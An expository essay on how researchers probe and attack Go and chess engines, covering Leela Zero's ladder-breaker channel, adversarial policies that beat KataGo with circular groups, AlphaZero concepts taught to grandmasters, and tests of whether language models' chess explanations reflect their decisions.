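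So a beginner can use an explicit strategy of following the diagonal and not starting the ladder if a defending stone is in the way. Ladder breakers can take more complicated forms, but this rule covers the basic case.

Ladders are harder for programs. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela points out that reading one to the end can take about 60 moves. Many Go programs, from the original AlphaGo to KataGo, therefore have separate code that works out ladders and passes the answer to the network. Leela Zero's network gets only the stone positions over the last eight turns and whose turn it is.

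### How Leela Zero's network detects a breaker

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) asked how this network distinguishes a working ladder from a blocked one. Du built 50 pairs of boards, with every board showing the start of a ladder and the attacker to move. The boards in a pair differed only in whether there was a breaker. The typical probability the network gave to the move that continues the ladder was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

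Du then used activation patching, the method researchers later used on Leela Chess Zero. Du ran the network on the board without a breaker, but replaced some of its activations with those from the board that had one. If L is the logarithm of the ladder move's probability, the effect of a patch is

(L(patched) − L(no breaker)) / (L(breaker) − L(no breaker))

An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network treated the open ladder as fully blocked.

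The network has 40 blocks, or layers, and each produces 256 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. Du patched channel 118 in the first five layers, which changed only 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers and had an effect of 79.9%. The average L was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, so the patch moved it from −0.925 to about −2.88, which corresponds to a probability of 5.6%. The next most influential channel had an effect of 15.7%.

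The signal appears almost as early as it can. Each layer contains two convolutions, so information travels at most two points per layer. In Du's main example, the breaker is too far away to affect the ladder move's point before the fourth layer. The first five layers can carry information a distance of only about ten points, so the network can account for more distant breakers only in later layers.

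Channel 118 does only part of the ladder reading. It seems to detect something like "a defending stone is on this diagonal", the condition in the beginner's rule. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely, but the channel hardly changed. Some other part of the network must therefore detect that a ladder has started, and Du did not locate it.

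Du also did not find a compact explanation of how the channel gets its values. Du searched for the earlier activations that feed it and found 154 combinations of layer and channel, but these reproduced only about 40% of its effect. After the first five layers, the information spreads widely through the network.

The result also covers a narrow set of ladders. Du studied one of the four diagonal directions in detail. Go is the same game when the board is rotated, but the network learned a separate mechanism for each direction. The other three appear to have similar early channels. Du used only two starting lengths because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders, whereas a person who follows the diagonal can use the same rule for any length. Players rarely play ladders out, so training probably included few long ones.

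### KataGo's circular groups

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training another program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained the adversary again. The new adversary won by getting KataGo to build a large circular group and then capturing it.

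KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often did not evaluate its position as losing until one move before the capture. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) explains that good players sometimes ignore an atari because the threatened stones may be worth less than a move elsewhere. But these loops were so large that losing one decided the game.

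With 4,096 visits per move (roughly, positions searched), KataGo is much stronger than any human player. The adversary, which used 600 visits per move, still won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The adversary's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo used a million visits and 72% when it used ten million, though the researchers played only 50 games at each level. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

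More search helped only partly, probably because KataGo's value output still predicts an easy win several moves before the capture. More search similarly failed on a few of Leela Chess Zero's forgotten puzzles, where the value output was wrong about the position after the winning move.

Amateurs easily beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats the amateurs. An Elo rating gives each player one number, so it cannot represent this cycle. In the terms that Zhou and Riis used for Nim, KataGo is closer to a champion than to an expert. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

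Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then reproduced the result without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

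Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another very strong program, without training against either. Those rates are low, but a player that amateurs can beat should win almost no games against programs this strong. Other people later used the weakness to beat several more programs.

### Why loops cause trouble

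Wu proposed an explanation in a comment on the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolution passes information only between neighbouring points, so a network might learn to count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, adding any liberties next to each one.

This works for a line of stones, even if it branches, because the count stops at the ends. A loop has no end. In an invented example, 20 stones form a ring with five liberties, and the total moves one stone per convolution. If n is the number of stones, L the number of liberties and t the number of convolutions, then after any number of complete laps the total is

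L × t / n

After 20 convolutions, the liberty count for the circular group is 5, which is correct. After 80, the count has gone round the group four times and reached 20. The network would then rate a group close to capture as having plenty of liberties.

In a later comment on Du's study, Wu suggested that the network also miscounts eyes in this way. A partial eye counted several times would look like two or more eyes, and in training a group with two eyes is almost always safe. This would explain KataGo's confidence better than extra liberties would, because a group with many liberties can still be in danger. It also avoids a problem with the liberty explanation. Du notes that KataGo receives liberty counts as input, so it should have less need to compute them.

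There is good evidence that the loop itself causes the error. Wu edited many of the misjudged positions to break the loop while keeping their other important features, including the surrounded group inside, and the error disappeared. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed only by a stone that completed or broke a loop. KataGo's activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed sharply in a few channels at layer 26. Later training on loops changed the same channels.

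None of this shows that the network counts anything twice. The comparison at layer 26 shows a difference but not what the channels compute, and the researchers did not patch the channels to see whether the judgement changed. Wu estimated a more than 70% chance that the explanation was broadly right.

The part of this explanation that blames convolutions now looks weaker. If it were right, a transformer should avoid the error, because attention connects distant points directly. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a Go transformer trained by self-play and estimates that it matched top human players at 32,768 visits. An adversary trained against the transformer won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits, again by capturing a loop. The original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

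This rules out convolutions as a necessary cause, but not double counting, since a transformer could also learn to pass totals between neighbours. Network design may still matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a purely convolutional network with one that also contained attention blocks. On 24 games involving the adversary, the attention blocks reduced what the researchers call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. They also raised accuracy on ladders from 59.15% to 80.01%.

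Self-play isn't necessary for the error either. Tseng and colleagues suggest it as a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore certain positions. But Ju and colleagues trained both networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional network still misjudged loops.

Large loops are rare in both kinds of training. Wu estimates that they matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, and says that when one appears in a professional game it usually makes the Go news. A method that fails only on loops would therefore barely hurt a network's results in training. This is the best-supported explanation for why the error arose, but attempts to fix the error suggest that rarity is not the whole problem.

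### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions with loops, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. After the researchers trained the adversary further against the repaired network, it began to win again with a slightly different loop.

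Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive repair. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary. The table gives the results for each network against an adversary trained to beat it:

| Network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
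| KataGo, 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*. The rows are not directly comparable because the adversaries received different amounts of training, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't mean that KataGo became worse at handling loops between December 2023 and May 2024.

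The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, the researchers trained a new adversary, which won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

But each repair worked better against the loops KataGo had practised on than against new ones. The adversaries varied the size and position of the loop and the stones inside it. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against. If rarity were the only obstacle, 18% of the training games should have been enough. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of loop without learning what they have in common.

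The researchers also found a fault unrelated to circular groups. KataGo sometimes gave away two stones, apparently because it treated recapturing one as legal when the rule against repeating a position forbade it. This happened even though the network's input marks moves that the rule forbids. An adversary using this fault won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it did less well against deeper search.

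Contributors released strong new KataGo networks in March and April 2026, according to KataGo's training site. KataGo has since released a transformer, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that it misreads complicated fights less often. Neither source gives results for circular groups. The introduction to Go Magic's interview with Wu, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, still lists these groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

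The 2025 and 2026 networks appear to have no published win rates comparable to those in the table. The new transformer may handle loops better, as the results of Ju and colleagues would suggest. But the earlier transformer lost to a loop, so the change of design alone is not good evidence that the weakness is fixed.

### Adding one or two stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for mistakes by taking positions from real games and adding one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. They then checked whether the program switched from a good move to a bad one.

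The researchers judged the positions using KataGo with 800 simulations per move, and gave it the best move from the original position as a hint. They counted a stone as meaningless if it changed the estimated chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points, and a move as wrong if it changed that chance by at least 50. In one example, Black can capture a large white group. After the researchers add two meaningless stones, KataGo saves four black stones instead and will probably lose the game.

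They tested KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table gives the share of games in which they found at least one altered position that produced a losing move:

| Simulations per move | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

The abstract gives 58% for the last figure, but in the detailed results that number is for a separate test of the predicted chance of winning. Each game had around 600,000 altered positions on average, and a single failure among them was enough for the game to count, so the percentages don't mean that KataGo usually fails when someone adds a stone.

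Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 examples from all the experiments and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. When the network played without search, they recognised all of its new moves as mistakes. When it used search, they recognised 70% as mistakes, because the errors it still made were subtler.

Lan and colleagues trace many of the failures to move order. The network takes recent moves as input and relies heavily on the last one. An added stone looks like the latest move and draws attention away from the real fight. Averaging the policy over two different move orders reduced the attack's success rate against the network alone from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

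Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo itself chose one of the pointless moves. An opponent also can't place stones for both sides. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a game into these positions. Their experiments therefore show that a small, irrelevant change can make the network misjudge a position, while the loops are a weakness that an opponent can exploit in an ordinary game.

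### Whether a readable strategy would have exposed the error

If Wu's explanation is right, a programmer who saw KataGo's method written down as "add your own liberties to your neighbour's total and pass it on" might well ask what happens when the stones form a ring. The usual fix is to mark each stone once it has been counted, which works for a group of any shape.

A less detailed description of KataGo would not have revealed its error with circular groups. If researchers had trained a probe to predict from KataGo's activations whether a group was safe, the probe could have been right nearly every time in a sample of ordinary games, because large loops are so rare. The researchers might then have concluded that KataGo evaluated the safety of groups correctly. To find the error in advance, they would have needed to know how the network computed safety, or to have thought of testing loops.

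Du's study includes a small example of predicting a fault from the network's weights before seeing it in the output. Du worked out that the network uses the top edge of the board to store information about passing, and that activity in the third row from the bottom leaks into the calculation. Du then predicted that the network would be more likely to pass in a particular position than in rotated copies of it, although rotation makes no difference in Go. The probability of passing was two to three times as high. The position was artificial and the fault was harmless.

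One reply is that written strategies have unforeseen faults too. Stockfish's programmers could read every term in its old evaluation formula, but Pálsson and Björnsson found that it often exaggerated the danger to a king. People who can read a rule may still not think of the case where it fails. Wu knew that KataGo used convolutions, but still described its trouble with loops as intuitive only "in retrospect".

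Outside testing can also reveal faults without any knowledge of how the network works. Leela Zero's users had already collected positions in which it failed to detect that a large group was in atari. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness with circular groups by training an opponent against it. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years, but nobody is known to have exploited the weakness before then.

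The reply is convincing about discovering faults but less so about repairing them. When the first adversary tricked KataGo into passing, Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that allows it to pass only when all its legal moves are inside territory it cannot lose. That adversary then lost all 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before. KataGo continued to misjudge circular groups despite years of extra training because the developers could supply examples but could not edit the method the network had learned. Passing is an easy case, though, since a short rule can decide when it is safe, whereas the safety of a large group often depends on an unfinished fight.

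## Teaching AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas to chess grandmasters

People first learned from AlphaGo and then AlphaZero by studying their games. Later, researchers at DeepMind and Oxford searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas new to human players and tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters. The grandmasters improved, but nobody wrote down what they had learned.

### Learning from the games

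In March 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, almost all of whom said no human would play it. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recounts that the engineers looked into the program and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose the move. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. He had thought AlphaGo only calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative.

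AlphaGo had learned from human play as well as from games against itself, as U of T Magazine's *AI Learns Everything It Knows from Humans* notes, so its engineers could get such an estimate from it. The number measured only how unusual the move was, so Go players had to work out the reasons for playing it themselves.

The chess players Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan analysed AlphaZero's games in their book *Game Changer* (2019). They described patterns such as its tendency to advance the pawns at the edges of the board, with moves like a4 and h4. According to The Decoder, Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, called AlphaZero an inspiration for his transformation as a player.

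"Consider advancing your h-pawn" is an explicit strategy that a club player can try in the next game, but it comes from watching AlphaZero play, so it may not match what makes the program choose the move. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues argue that people who study the games tend to find ideas that fit what they already know. They therefore started from the network, without a list of human concepts. They published a revised version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

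### Comparing the chosen line with rejected ones

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that the network represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, given by a list of numbers v with one entry for each activation. McGrath and colleagues made a similar assumption when they probed for known human concepts, but they had labelled examples to learn from.

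Schut and colleagues got their examples from AlphaZero's search. For each position, they took the line that the search rated best and one that was clearly worse, with a value at least 0.20 lower or noticeably fewer visits. They ran the positions in both lines through the network and recorded the activations. A computer then found the list v with the smallest total

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

for which, at every step t,

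v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t)

Here z⁺(t) is the list of activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) is the list at the same step of the rejected line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected line at every step. Keeping the total small pushes most entries of v to zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can find the best solution.

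A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as printed, so a usable version needs a margin. Suppose the left side must exceed the right by at least 1 and the layer has only three activations. The chosen line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 1, 0) at the first step and (2, −1, 1) at the second. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a difference of 1 at both steps. It uses only the first activation because no other activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps.

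The researchers added conditions from rejected lines that branch off later. They also ran the method with the inequality reversed to find things AlphaZero played to prevent, such as losing a piece.

Finding a vector this way proves little, because a pair of lines supplies at most a few dozen conditions for thousands of activations, so a suitable v will nearly always exist. Like a probe, the vector can also fit accidental patterns. Schut and colleagues expected many of their vectors to represent familiar ideas or to apply to only one position, so they used two filters to remove these.

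They first tested the method on concepts people had already labelled. The conditions held in 99% of new comparisons for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes such as knight outposts, and 76% for the terms of Stockfish's old formula. Pushing the activations towards the vector for a strategic theme could also make AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence that the network uses those vectors, but the experiment did not cover the new concepts.

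### Filtering for ideas that are teachable and new

The researchers looked for ideas AlphaZero had learned late by comparing the final network with a version 75 Elo points weaker. From AlphaZero's games, they kept 3,974 positions in which the two versions chose different moves.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same conditions hold between AlphaZero's best line and a worse one. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network's preferred move in less than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to copy the final network's policy on some of the prototypes, then measured how often the two networks agreed on the rest.

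Training on any positions from a stronger player's games might help, so Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more on that concept than those trained on random positions. In the examples they plot, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. The rule for choosing students removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

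The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from each source through the network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into its policy and value heads, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. The raw inputs varied in almost the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the grandmasters', so the difference arises inside the network.

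They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of these directions:

novelty = (error with directions from human games) − (error with directions from AlphaZero's games)

A concept passed if its novelty was positive however many directions they used. This removed a further 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

A positive score means that the vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. It doesn't show that no human has had the idea, because grandmasters may know a plan that seldom appears in their games. The vectors also came from positions in AlphaZero's own games, which probably favored those games in the comparison. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is hard to judge without a detailed description of the idea in words, which their method does not produce.

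### A queen move away from the attack

In one of the resulting puzzles, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1, to bring it to c4 and regroup on the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, White cannot break through on the kingside, and the queen move is the only way to keep an advantage, even though it takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond.

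AlphaZero's lines show how the plan can work. If Black answers by moving the queen to e5, White moves its own queen to c4, exchanges a knight for Black's bishop on e6, and then captures on c6 with the queen.

In the longer main line, White puts a rook on c2, behind the knight on c5, and a bishop on a4, and then attacks Black's queen with the e-pawn. The queen goes to d5. White's bishop captures on c6, the queen recaptures, and White's knight moves from c5 to b3. The knight now attacks Black's rook on d4, and its move opens the c-file, so White's rook attacks the queen.

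A player can follow all this and see why the queen move is good if Black replies in these ways. As with any principal variation, the line gives the moves without the general idea behind them. The researchers describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. A player could not use this description to decide when to stop attacking and regroup.

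The grandmaster who received this puzzle missed the plan and chose the rook capture, thinking it was White's only way to equalise. Schut and colleagues speculate that people feel committed to an attack they have started, while AlphaZero changes plans more easily.

### The study with four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player received puzzles for three or four concepts, with different concepts for different players, and solved them at home in three phases:

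1. The player spent two hours on four puzzles for each concept, giving a move and written thoughts for each.
2. The player spent one hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main line and some alternatives.
3. The player spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers count 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but they count the first set twice, so each player saw about 24 to 32 different positions. They never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's notes contained no incorrect reasoning.

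| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% afterwards. The fourth player's result is slightly uncertain, because the published gain of 6 percentage points fits a score of 7 out of 16, not 7 out of 15.

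The players called some of the ideas "clever", "something new" and "not natural". In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the normal move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. This detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and is better, but would be lost if the pawn were not on h6.

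After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained that the pawn on h6 made one of Black's plans less attractive and gave White a target for a pawn advance. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept in the first phase and two of the four new ones in the last phase.

Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but not in a later one. In the later puzzle, the grandmaster rejected the pawn advance a4 because Black could reply by moving a rook to c5 and try to keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing its own pawn. Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster probably did not learn this concept.

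### How far to trust the improvement

Four players is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error appears to be too low. Scores can change only by whole puzzles, and any set of changes that fits the published counts has a standard error of at least 0.3. At best, the gain is still distinguishable from zero, but much less clearly than with the reported error. Even this calculation treats the concepts as independent, although each player supplied the results for three or four of them.

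The study also lacked a control group. Schut and colleagues had trained some student networks on random positions to separate the effect of a concept from the effect of teaching in general, but they had no comparable group of grandmasters. Players who studied random AlphaZero games might have improved as much, either through practice with the format or by learning to prefer quiet, surprising moves. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely with top players, who routinely look for non-obvious ideas. Student networks trained on one concept also improved on unrelated positions, which gives some reason for concern.

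The choice of puzzles makes the results harder to generalise. The researchers removed positions where AlphaZero's evaluation was unreliable or where the correct result was already known from endgame tables, and kept only those where an earlier AlphaZero preferred a different move. These are sensible ways to get hard puzzles with trustworthy answers, but they select positions where copying AlphaZero is most likely to help. The researchers divided the puzzles randomly between the first and last phases, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty. However, each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so chance differences could be large.

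The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not always the same as playing well. In one position, AlphaZero, playing Black, chose a pawn move that forced a draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves kept the draw without risk and gave White a chance to go wrong, so the pawn move was "practically definitely a wrong move." AlphaZero chooses moves as if its opponent were equally strong, so such a chance does not count in a move's favor. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because in the last phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another.

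### Learned, but not stated

The study probably transferred something from AlphaZero to the grandmasters, but it did not make the strategy explicit, because nobody produced a rule or description that another player could read and apply. No player could use the vector during a game, although it is precise. The puzzles are easy to study, but the players had to work out for themselves what these examples had in common.

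The researchers wrote that the concept that includes the bishop move to g5 "seems to exploit tactical motifs" in the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive aims. Many good chess plans fit this description. The researchers admitted that it may not be clear what the puzzles have in common for AlphaZero.

They also looked for statistical links between the new concepts and human ones. For example, they linked the bishop concept to gaining space and recapturing material. But the full network contained 29% of all possible links, so finding a few for any one concept is weak evidence of its meaning.

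The grandmasters could give explicit reasons for particular moves, as one did for provoking the pawn to h6, and AlphaZero's lines support that reason. But knowing why one bishop move works is different from being able to state the idea that connects it with the other puzzles. A grandmaster may recognise the next example of the idea without being able to say how, and the strategy is then implicit in the grandmaster as well as in the network.

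To test for an explicit strategy, researchers could ask the grandmasters to write down what they had learned, then give these descriptions, but not the puzzles, to other strong players. If those players chose AlphaZero's moves more often than players who had read general advice, the descriptions would contain at least part of the idea.

Been Kim, a DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the study, now works on transferring at least some of a network's knowledge to people. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports this in its summary of an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. Kim draws on the educational idea of a "zone of proximal development", which is what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Top grandmasters were suitable students because AlphaZero's ideas might be just within their reach.

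Huckins thinks the players' comments suggest some explicit understanding, but finds it hard to tell how complete it was. Huckins also points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A chess player can win with an idea without putting it into words, but Huckins thinks scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a method they could not fully explain to colleagues.

### Putting an engine's knowledge into words

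Language models can write the verbal explanations that Schut and colleagues' method leaves out, but in 2024 a language model commenting on chess without help often described pieces that were not on the board. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), Kim, Goh and colleagues tried to correct this with information from Leela Chess Zero's network.

They took their concepts from the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation formula and found a direction for each one in Leela's last shared layer, using positions where the term was especially high or low. To explain a move, they measured each concept before and after the move and selected those that changed most. They gave these to the language model GPT-4o, along with the engine's evaluation and a list of the attacks on the board.

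In one example, Black moves the queen to d3. On its own, GPT-4o wrongly wrote that the move avoided exchanges. When given the selected concepts, including Black's passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) and White's king safety, it wrote that the queen supported the advance of the pawn on c3.

Five experienced club players judged comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.36 for correctness alone, 0.43 with the engine's evaluation and 0.60 with the concepts as well. Comments that people had posted online scored 0.62. The improvement came mainly from avoiding simple mistakes:

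| Error in the comment | GPT-4o alone | With evaluation and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal move or missing piece | 46% | 20% |
| Misunderstood immediate advantage | 46% | 26% |
| Misunderstood long-term advantage | 28% | 28% |
| Wrong evaluation of the move or position | 32% | 34% |

The method did not reduce errors about long-term advantages, which are central to many of AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans. It also used only Stockfish's concepts, so it could not label ideas that were missing from the formula.

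The judges checked whether the comments were true of the position, not whether they explained why Leela chose the move. A move can greatly change how a position scores on a concept even if that concept didn't influence the choice. For instance, bringing the queen out usually increases mobility, even when the engine chose the move because it stops checkmate.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) gets more specific explanations by comparing two candidate moves. It identifies what becomes true after the first but not after the second, such as a knight having no safe squares. It then scores the explanation by how well the same idea separates good positions from bad ones elsewhere, which is a useful test of whether a player could apply the idea again.

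Newer language models did badly on this test when only asked for an explanation. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2%, and their explanations often relied on superficial observations. A procedure for finding reusable ideas raised the scores to 29.6% and 20.5%. But the researchers say the score does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. An idea could pass just because it is sound chess advice, such as "when ahead, trade queens".

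In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), another language model acts as a grandmaster and rates the explanations. It checks for illegal moves, mistaken analysis and insufficient justification. These checks cover only the quality of the chess and the writing.

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, used 200 endgame puzzles to test whether language models' explanations match their decisions. If an explanation reflects the decision, a reader should be able to work out the move from it. Working out the move was easy with the full explanations but much harder after Parfenova removed explicit hints about it. After the strictest removal, it was only slightly easier with the explanations than from the board alone.

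The text still had some effect on the models' choices. When Parfenova substituted a plausible explanation from a different puzzle, the correct move became less likely. So an explanation can influence a move without accurately describing why the model would have chosen it.

Researchers could test a comment about a chess engine more directly, with interventions like those of Lin and colleagues on Leela. To test the comment that Leela moved the queen to d3 to support a passed pawn, for example, they could check whether weakening the network's representation of that pawn makes the queen move less likely.
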